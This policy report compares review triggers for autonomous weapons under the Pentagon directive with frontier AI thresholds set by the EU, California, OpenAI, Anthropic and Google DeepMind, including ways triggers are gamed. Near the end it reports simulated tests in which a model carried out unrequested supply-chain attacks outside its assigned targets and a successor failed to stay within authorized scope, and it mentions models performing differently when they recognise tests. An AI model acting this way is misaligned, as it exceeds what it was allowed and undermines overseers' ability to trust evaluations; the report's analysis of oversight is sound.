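The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the *High* level in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

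In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

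Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets *CB-1* if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. *CB-2* concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The AI research threshold covers models that dramatically speed up AI progress. The 2025 policy's benchmark for this was two years of progress, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, in one year.

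For CB-1, Anthropic filters weapons-related requests and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The 2026 policy relies heavily on the company's published reports on its models' risks and how it is managing them. The company used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell short, but whether it would do so may now depend on what its competitors are doing.

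Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before an external launch. For advanced AI research levels, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale use inside the company.

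These are all capability thresholds, but some depend more on assessed risk than others. Testers can check much of OpenAI's High cyber level directly by giving the model networks to attack. For CB-1, they also have to judge what a person with basic training could do without the model, to tell whether its help is significant. Google DeepMind's cyber level requires an estimate of expected harm, which combines probability with severity, much as the military risk table does.

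The AI research thresholds pose a different problem. Doubling the speed of AI progress is an effect of using a model, so a company may see it only after its researchers have used the model for some time. Forecasts and tests on research tasks can give earlier warning, but they bring back the uncertainty that a measured threshold should reduce.

### How capability differs from autonomy

A capability threshold resembles the Pentagon's autonomy trigger because both depend on what a system can do. Deciding that a model can carry out an attack doesn't require estimating how often it will be involved in one.

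A weapon's autonomy is usually in its specification, but an AI developer has to test a model to find out whether it has a particular skill. Training a model to be good at many things, including writing software, may also make it good at attacking networks, even if the developer didn't want that. A failed test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than a missing part is that a weapon lacks autonomy, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time.

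The timing of review also depends on when a model can be tested. Developers can forecast a model's skills from earlier models, but they can't measure them until they have a version to test. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, so it comes closest to the Pentagon's first approval, which precedes formal development. But much of the training may be over by the time a test shows that a model has reached the Critical level.

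The third difference is that AI companies consider harm when they set their thresholds. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers both a net launcher and a cruise missile, whereas companies choose which capabilities trigger review by considering who might use them and how many people might die. This spares companies from reviewing models that could do little harm. But they can miss a danger they did not think of, and people can argue about words like "significantly" in a way that they can't argue about whether a gun waits for a command.

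Autonomy also has gray areas, such as lock-on-after-launch missiles. But arguments about these cases are about what the operator selects, and they don't require estimating how many people might be hurt.

### The dispute over compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, made the main case for triggers based on compute. Developers can easily calculate compute in advance, and outsiders can check the figure, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter, not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs.

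Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued against this approach the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She considered the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models were regularly beating much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and fine-tuning, tools and step-by-step reasoning can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. If governments did use compute, she wanted thresholds that were updated as the field changed, for example by covering the models trained with the most compute each year. She also wanted them paired with an index that combined several measures of risk.

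Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, and they differ mainly about how much a first filter misses. A false alarm does little harm if the closer look is quick and the model is then released from further review. A miss is much more serious, and Hooker's examples are mostly misses. Her argument is therefore stronger against California's rule than against the EU's, because the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed, while California has to pass another law.

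In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies first set a limit on risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a certain kind of attack. It estimates that 50 groups a year try such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success without AI. The total risk is then about 1 in 200,000. To reach the limit, the model would have to raise each group's chance to 1 in 500,000, a twentyfold increase. The company can now look for tests that show when a model gives that much help, so its engineers don't need to estimate the probability of an attack for each new model.

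The inputs are the weak point. If 500 groups try each year instead of 50, a twofold increase is enough to reach the limit. A company with bad information about attackers would set the threshold in the wrong place, and its tests would not reveal the mistake. Still, publishing the numbers gives critics something more specific to dispute than a company's claim that a capability is "significant".

Since 2024, the argument has shifted toward how to keep a compute threshold up to date. The European Commission's guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but the most suitable approach at present. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks.

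In 2025 France and Germany were pushing to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, written for MLex, a regulatory news service. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher who has warned about AI risk, also supported revising it. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

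Whether tens of models is too many depends on what happens to them. The filter that Heim and Koessler proposed would leave a manageable number to look at. But in the EU, a model that crosses the threshold gets the full set of duties unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, so each false alarm burdens the developer more. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also let through more small, capable models, which was Hooker's concern.

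Another problem is that developers have been getting better results by letting models compute for longer when they answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this kind of computing could derail governance based on training compute. California's count covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which have also grown, but not the compute a model uses when it answers. Two users could therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much computing they pay for, and the threshold would not reflect the difference.

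*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the developer instead of the model, with triggers such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. Such a trigger would not depend on how a company divides its compute between training and use. The revenue tests in California and New York partly follow this approach, but they apply only after the compute test, so a rich company that trains nothing above 10^26 operations has no duties under either law.

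California will review its definitions every year, and the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers find out early, if possible before training, whether the law covers them. Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds for much the same reasons. A capability threshold would do badly on all three criteria, so the review seems more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace it with another measure.

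### One model, every trigger

The table shows how these triggers apply to a hypothetical model trained with 8 x 10^25 FLOP. The model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended company network, but it can't find unknown flaws across many critical systems by itself. It has no unusual skill in biology or chemistry and speeds up its developer's research only a little. The developer had $700 million in revenue last year. Each company's policy is applied as if that company had built the model.

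| Trigger | Kind | Does the model meet it? | What follows, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, more than 10^25 FLOP | Input as a proxy for capability | Yes, eight times over | Notice to the Commission, possibly before training starts, then testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California, more than 10^26 operations | Input as a proxy | No, it is at 80 percent of the line | Nothing |
| New York, more than 10^26 operations (from 2027) | Input as a proxy | No | Nothing |
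| California and New York, revenue over $500 million | Feature of the developer | Yes, but only matters above 10^26 | Nothing |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Measured capability | Yes | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Measured capability | No | Nothing |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Measured capability, with a judgement about harm | No, they concern other weapons | Nothing |
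| Anthropic, AI research | Measured capability | No | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level | Measured capability, with an estimate of expected harm | Depends on the estimate | If yes, a safety case review before external launch |
| Pentagon, senior review | Functional property | No, the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities | Nothing |

California's law does not apply to this model, although a large enough cyberattack without human oversight is one of the catastrophes the law is meant to address. The EU rule does apply, but the developer's cyber tests did not trigger it. A model trained with the same compute but with no hacking ability would also have triggered the rule, though its developer might have had a better chance of rebutting the presumption. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the model would meet none of the compute triggers.

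Now suppose the developer spends another 3 x 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing fiction. This brings the total to 1.1 x 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under California law and, given the company's revenue, makes the company a large frontier developer. It must publish a safety framework and, when it releases the model, a summary of its risk assessments, even though the extra training did not improve the model's ability to attack networks.

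## How often have these reviews been carried out?

The number of weapons that have gone through senior review is not public. It seems to have been zero for the first ten years of the directive, and officials have declined to give a figure since 2023.

### What officials have disclosed

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019). The Congressional Research Service made a similar but weaker claim that year, covering only what was public. Human Rights Watch quotes its reasoning that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons, so no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

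In 2022 Horowitz, whose office was then preparing the revision, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (FedScoop, *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, 2022).

Officials' answers changed after the new directive took effect on January 25, 2023. Five days later, an official told a briefing for civil society groups that the department was constantly discussing whether particular weapons should go to review, but that he could not comment on individual ones. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of similar refusals. But in August one official, a senior expert on autonomy, told the outlet that the department had "started that process" and that the details were "not unclassified". The remark may mean that a weapon was under review, or only that the new working group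 had begun to meet.

DefenseScoop also asked whether the department had assessed any autonomous weapon. The spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason. In 2019 the department gave a total without naming a weapon, so a wish to protect individual programs doesn't fully explain why it wouldn't answer this time. That wish explains more if the total is now one or two, since an adversary might guess which programs they were.

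The Congressional Research Service has also become less definite about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Defense Primer* (2022), a short guide for Congress, said that the country did not have them. The *Defense Primer* (2025) said only that the country was not known to have them. The *Defense Primer* (2026) said that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or had already done so. The change could reflect new weapons or just more careful drafting. Even the 2022 statement depends on a narrow definition. The Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, since 1980, and in automatic mode it picks and shoots its own targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) treats it as an autonomous weapon that is exempt from senior review.

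### Reports owed to Congress

Congress has imposed a reporting duty in each of its last three annual defense authorization acts, which set military policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and to describe and explain the change. The committees should therefore learn of the rewrite that Trump ordered even if the public does not.

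Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 goes further and requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through the end of 2029. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) sets out what must be in it:

- weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates
- weapons that received a waiver, with dates
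- weapons now under review
- weapons that officials reviewed and did not approve

The department must submit the report in unclassified form, though it can put details in a classified annex. The first was due on December 31, 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the secretary decides which earlier periods are relevant, so the report did not necessarily have to go back to 2012.

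Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the department has 30 days after issuing a waiver to explain its rationale, describe the weapon and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The directive's waiver clause requires none of this. Congress would still learn of a waiver only after it was issued, and in a war the weapon might already be in use by then.

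As of early December 2026, no unclassified copy of the first yearly report seems to be public. A report submitted in unclassified form doesn't have to be published. When the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026, almost three months after the deadline, it mentioned the reporting requirement but no results. The department may have been late, or the committees may have received the report and not released it.

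The four lists can also omit any weapon that a service decides is exempt, because no senior official reviews it and no deputy secretary grants a waiver for it. A report with four empty lists could therefore mean that the military has no autonomous weapons or that it has hundreds of exempt ones.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate draft of the next defense act that would write the senior review into law. The draft would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and would create a central database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Congress could eventually use this data to compare reviewed weapons with exempt ones and see whether the exemptions cover the safe cases. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang is uncertain whether the Senate text will become law.

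### Why there might be no reviews

The simplest explanation is that nothing qualified for review. The directive leaves out research, early prototypes and field experiments. In early 2023 even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's crewless ships, were still at that stage, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*.

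More recent official statements support this explanation less than they seem to. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If that meant that a person picks every target, there would be no autonomous American weapons to review. But the Phalanx picks its own targets once a sailor switches it to automatic. Another official told Bloomberg the same month, in a story carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement leaves out weapons that select targets without AI, which the directive also covers.

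Exemptions probably account for more. In 2019, the year of the spokesperson's statement, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, described three programs that look like candidates for exemption. One was the Sea Hunter, a 135-ton ship that had sailed from Hawaii to California by itself and might one day attack submarines. Another was an Army system for tanks that could pick targets and aim the gun at them. The third was the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, which the center said could choose vehicles to attack "without human say-so". The Pentagon had just asked Congress for money to buy more than a thousand of these missiles.

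All three could have stayed out of senior review for ordinary reasons. The Sea Hunter had no weapons yet, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The tank system would be semi-autonomous if a soldier made the final choice of target. The missile would also be semi-autonomous if crews fired it only when its seeker was likely to find just the targets they had chosen. These readings are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because the department hasn't published its reasoning.

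The 2023 revision allowed more such cases. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in the new exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though they have people inside, and the weapon would not have needed senior approval.

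According to Breaking Defense, the other possible reading of the 2019 statement is that weapons had received waivers, since a weapon with a waiver has not been "required" to undergo review. No public evidence of a waiver exists, and this reading does not fit well with Horowitz's 2022 account. A service would ask for a waiver only if it thought its weapon needed review, and by then it would have had to raise the matter with the officials who run the process.

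Secrecy can't easily explain the first decade either, because officials twice gave an unequivocal answer. The spokesperson may not have known about the most secret programs, but Horowitz was in a better position to know. Secrecy is the obvious explanation for the years since 2023, when there may have been several reviews or none.

The process may also have discouraged people from seeking a review. Allen argued for CSIS in 2022 that the best proof of the review's rigor was that no organization in the department "has even tried" to pass it. At the time, a weapon had to meet 11 requirements beyond the usual ones, each needing considerable evidence, and get the signature of the country's highest-ranking officer. Scharre gave Breaking Defense another reason, that the 2012 directive didn't explain whom to approach or how to begin.

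Horowitz disputes that the review is much of an obstacle. He describes it as a simple checklist based on rules that weapons have to meet anyway, and blames myths about the directive for creating "imaginary — and then real — barriers". He writes that many people inside the department believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. The colonel who said that a human had to authorize each engagement worked on counter-drone defenses, many of which the directive exempts by name.

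Allen and Horowitz could both be right, because a program manager who has heard that the review is terrible won't find out that it is a checklist. Whether this is a failure depends on what one wants from the review. If engineers kept an operator in charge of targets to avoid the paperwork, people who worry about machines choosing whom to kill got what they wanted without a single review, while people who worry about losing a war to a faster enemy got a needless delay. Neither group can measure the effect, because there is no record of weapons that nobody proposed.

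For the years up to 2022, the likeliest account combines immature technology, broad exemptions and some discouragement. How much each contributed is a guess.

### How much can a zero show?

Suppose that over ten years the services worked on 20 weapons that might have needed senior review, and that each had a 10% chance of needing it. If nobody granted waivers and the services followed the process honestly, the chance of seeing no reviews would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. That outcome would be unusual but not strange.

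The chance that no reviews took place depends heavily on the number of candidates. It is 59% with 5 candidates, 12% with 20, and about 0.5% with 50. With 50, it would be hard to believe that there had been no reviews. If half of the weapons that needed review got a waiver, the chance with 20 candidates rises from 12% to 36%.

Now suppose that the services describe nearly every borderline weapon as exempt, so only 1% of candidates reach the senior officials. The chance of seeing no reviews among 20 candidates is then 82%, nearly seven times what it would be if the services correctly referred a tenth of them. Seeing no reviews would be decent evidence of wrongful exemptions, but only for someone who already knows that there were about 20 candidates and that about a tenth should have qualified. With 5 candidates, the chance of no reviews is 95% with wrongful exemptions and 59% without them,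 so seeing none hardly distinguishes the two cases.

The calculation also treats each weapon as a separate case, but one lawyer's reading of an exemption could settle a dozen cases at once. This makes a count of zero more likely than the formula implies.

### The drone programs of 2025 and 2026

A count of zero reviews meant little in 2019, but it would mean more now because the number of weapons that might need review is probably growing fast. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. That office now leads Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. On October 1 the Army told its organizations to speed up work on a list of systems, including "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles, so that units have them by fiscal year 2028, according to National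 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

We can't tell from these names whether the systems are autonomous weapons, because military officials often call a vehicle autonomous when it only steers itself. When Hicks launched Replicator in 2023, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, she said that its systems were not synonymous with autonomous weapons. Even people who write about the definitions disagree about them, as Tan complains, so two analysts could reasonably count the Army's list differently. But if any of the Army's new guns or vehicles will choose their own targets, and no exemption applies, they need senior review. Because the deadline is in 2028, some requests for review should already have been submitted.

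The department's new way of buying drones could force decisions about review. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run Project Agincourt, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Combat counts as fielding, so an autonomous drone would need senior approval, an exemption or a waiver before it could prove itself in battle. Unless the rewritten directive changes this, the yearly reports to Congress should start to contain entries. If they stay empty while such drones are used in combat, the most likely reason will be exemptions.

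Anthropic refused to accept contract changes that removed limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon doesn't want a supplier to rule out such uses, but not that the Pentagon has a weapon waiting for review.

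### Frontier AI, where the triggers go off

By contrast, AI models have often met the triggers for frontier AI review. In *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. That count is old, and the MLex report of April 2026 suggested that tens more were on the way. Epoch has to estimate many of the figures because developers often don't publish them, but outsiders can make such estimates from what is known about a company's chips and training runs, which they can't do for autonomous weapons.

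However, a model can cross the threshold without being reviewed. Many of those models came out before the EU's duties applied, and a developer can contest the presumption. The count gives a rough number of candidates for review, and no such number is available for the Pentagon.

The companies' capability thresholds have also triggered stricter rules. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. This was a precaution, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), so the company applied the stricter rules without having settled whether the model met the definition. By contrast, a military service that isn't sure whether its missile is autonomous can decide that it isn't, and need not tell the public.

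About six months later, on August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later.

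The "Critical" designation changed who could use which capabilities. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A model at the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework thus reached the public within days, in restricted form. This is consistent with the framework, which calls for safeguards and does not ban release, so "Critical" works differently from the box marked "Do not develop or field the system".

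On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on a software supply chain outside its assigned targets, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The same day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The shelved model is the AI equivalent of a weapon that officials reviewed and did not approve, and the public heard about it within weeks or months rather than not at all.

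Outsiders can date the steps in OpenAI's review process and argue about whether the company took them in the right order, which they cannot do with the Pentagon's. This does not make OpenAI's process better. The company decided for itself that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough.

### What a gate has to record

Anyone who wants to judge whether a gate works needs more than a list of approvals. At a minimum, the people who run it should write down:

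- every system that someone considered for review, whether or not it went further
- every decision that a system did not need review, and the exemption or reading of a definition behind it
- every waiver, with the reason and an end date
- the outcome of each review, including refusals, conditions and requests that the sponsor withdrew
- every later change to an approved system that someone judged too small for a new review

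Decisions that a weapon needs no review are the easiest to leave out of a report and the most informative. For example, two countries could each consider 40 weapons and review none. The first might find that 38 were defensive guns on crewed ships and that an operator chose the targets for the other 2. The second might classify 30 drones as semi-autonomous even though all of them had a mode for finding and attacking targets on their own. Both would report zero reviews to their legislatures, and only the record of exemptions would show that the second country had exempted weapons it should have reviewed.

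The Pentagon already has much of this information. Programs are supposed to record their exemptions in writing, and Congress gets the lists of approvals, refusals and waivers. The department could add the number of weapons under each exemption to its yearly report without naming them. It could also count the questions that reach the working group. In 2023 Horowitz described the group as a clearing house for people asking whether their system falls under the review, so a log of their questions would be the nearest thing to a list of candidates for review. The log would miss programs that the review deterred before anyone asked about them.

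Recording the reasons for refusals but not for approvals can do harm. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes an October 2026 memo meant to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to a central task force, and if an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. This makes refusals easy to count and keeps requests from being ignored. But the release mentions no duty to explain approvals, so an official with doubts will find it less work to approve a request.

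AI rules have a gap similar to the missing exemptions. A company that estimates its compute at just below the EU's threshold sends no notice, so the Commission may never see how the company made the estimate.

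## How can a review trigger be gamed?

People can keep a system out of review by describing it so that it doesn't meet the trigger, by leaving part of it outside the rule's boundary, or by changing the rule. Doing any of these to escape review is *threshold gaming*. People also do these things for honest reasons, so an unreviewed system isn't proof that anyone cheated.

### Describing the system

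The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by how people intend to use them. A weapon that could act alone therefore fits both definitions if nobody intends to let it. The Department of Defense settles such cases by intended use. Its flow chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

Tan gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the defense company Anduril. They can recognize and track targets, hunt in coordinated swarms and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can step in, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which would make the same hardware semi-autonomous.

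An army may have good reasons to hold a drone back like this, but a procedure, and perhaps a software setting, keeps the drone in its exempt class, and either can change long after the sponsor has recorded the exemption. The Department of Defense tries to prevent this by telling commanders to use each weapon in line with its "approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous". If jamming cuts the link between a unit and its drones, the commander has a strong motive to let the drones choose targets, and must first recognize that this requires approval from Washington.

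A *nominal operator*, who formally selects every target but has no real chance to judge any of them, raises a similar problem. Suppose software proposes 30 targets a minute and a soldier confirms each one with a button, which leaves two seconds per target. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time for the decision. The department does require controls that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, including for semi-autonomous weapons. But a weapon that broke this rule would still count as semi-autonomous, so the senior officials, whose job includes checking the role of human judgment, might never see it.

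The same few words can describe different arrangements. According to NDTV, the military's new targeting doctrine looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a person initiates them. Under the directive, a weapon that selected and engaged targets this way would be autonomous, even with a person watching. Tan adds that contractors often describe products in whatever terms will win a contract. A company might therefore emphasize autonomy in its brochure and the human operator in its paperwork, without saying anything false in either.

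For AI models, the equivalent description is the developer's report of what its tests found. A developer can truthfully report that it found no dangerous capability after only a brief search, and it has a reason to stop looking early if a finding would delay a release. Models may also perform differently when they recognize a test. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

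A developer near a compute threshold has some choice in the figure it reports, though compute seems to leave less room for this than other triggers do. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give one method of estimating training compute from the hardware and another from the model's architecture. Suppose a developer runs 8,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. An honest engineer might defend an estimate that the chips averaged either 50% or 47% of their top speed. At 50%, the total is about 1.04 x 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. At 47%, it is about 9.7 x 10^24, just below.

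### Leaving the decision outside the weapon

The directive applies to weapon systems but relies on the department's general dictionary to define the term. In a 2026 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose counting targeting software as a weapon system. They argue that the common picture of a weapon system as a drone or a missile is out of date because the choice of target is moving into the software that commands the drones.

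Bondar and Mande's evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions. A typical mission needs three to six people for a single drone, so armies have a strong reason to automate. Ukraine's Delta software already combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports to show units what is around them. Bondar and Mande expect such software to eventually make decisions along the whole *kill chain*, the steps from detecting a target to striking it.

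Suppose one program buys cheap drones that fly to given coordinates and explode. Another buys software that finds enemy trucks and sends their coordinates to the drones. The drones don't select targets. The software has no warhead, so its buyers might say it isn't a weapon system, which would put it outside the directive. Each program could file truthful paperwork that describes no autonomous weapon, even though the two products together find and destroy trucks with no person involved.

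Software can't count as the operator who selects the trucks. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes, it defines an operator as a person. No operator chose the trucks, so the drones can't be semi-autonomous. It makes most sense to treat the drones and the software as one autonomous weapon, but someone has to look at both programs at once to see this.

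Tan agrees that autonomy may come to lie in a network of platforms more than in any one weapon, but proposes a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would keep its definitions and state where such software falls under them. Bondar and Mande propose a wider definition, but they don't want to slow things down either. They want the military to start experimenting with autonomy now and warn that Russia is already learning from its own use.

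Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee draft that would extend the directive to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and said that the military had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Human planners with different expertise check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its plan.

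The draft calls for guidelines, which need not include senior approval. It also brings back the word "intended". A general-purpose chatbot that planners used to draw up target lists might fall outside the guidelines, because its makers intended it for office work.

### What a compute count leaves out

A compute count covers the training of one model, but some of that model's ability can come from another model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the larger model took 2 x 10^26 FLOP to train. The developer uses 10^24 FLOP to generate its answers and 4 x 10^24 to train the smaller model on them. Under the EU law's preamble, generating artificial training data counts, so the smaller model's total is 5 x 10^24, half the EU's threshold. The larger model's training apparently doesn't count, although the smaller model may have acquired much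 of the larger one's skill on some tasks.

A trigger based on training compute also doesn't count reasoning at run time. A rule could count the computing that users buy, but the developer can't know that amount when it has to decide whether to notify anyone.

The EU has dealt with the gap created by another company's later fine-tuning in the most detail. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that this leaves out most fine-tuning, and presents this exclusion as a way of balancing regulation with innovation.

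A company above the limit usually has modest duties, because it has to document only its own changes to the model. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company must meet every systemic-risk duty and notify the Commission.

The directive's test for a modified weapon is whether features such as its mission or environment "substantially differ" from what officials approved, with no numerical threshold. The table applies both tests to a hypothetical model trained with 6 x 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's limit for a modifier is a third of that, 2 x 10^25 FLOP.

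| Change to the model | Compute for the change | EU guideline | The directive's test, if it applied to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security firm trains it to find software flaws | 3 x 10^24, or 5% | No new provider | Probably a new review, because the mission is new |
| A publisher improves its prose in 20 languages | 2.4 x 10^25, or 40% | New provider with full systemic-risk duties | Probably no new review |
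| An operator moves it from drafting reports to running a power grid | None | No new provider | Probably a new review, because the environment is new |

The EU's guideline covers only the publisher, which has done the least worrying thing of the three. The guideline's advantage is that the publisher can calculate before it starts whether it is covered. Under the directive's test, all three companies would have to argue about what "substantially" means, and each would prefer the reading that spares it a review.

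The guideline also covers a modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original took. If the company can't estimate the figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24. The security firm is just under that. If it spent 4 x 10^24, it would be over this limit but well under the one based on the original compute, so it gains nothing by not asking for the figure. But if two companies modified the model in turn, using 1.5 x 10^25 each, they would together add half the original compute, and it seems that neither would be a new provider.

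According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, anything the original developer later does to a model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer therefore can't restart the compute count by renaming the model or hiring a contractor to fine-tune it.

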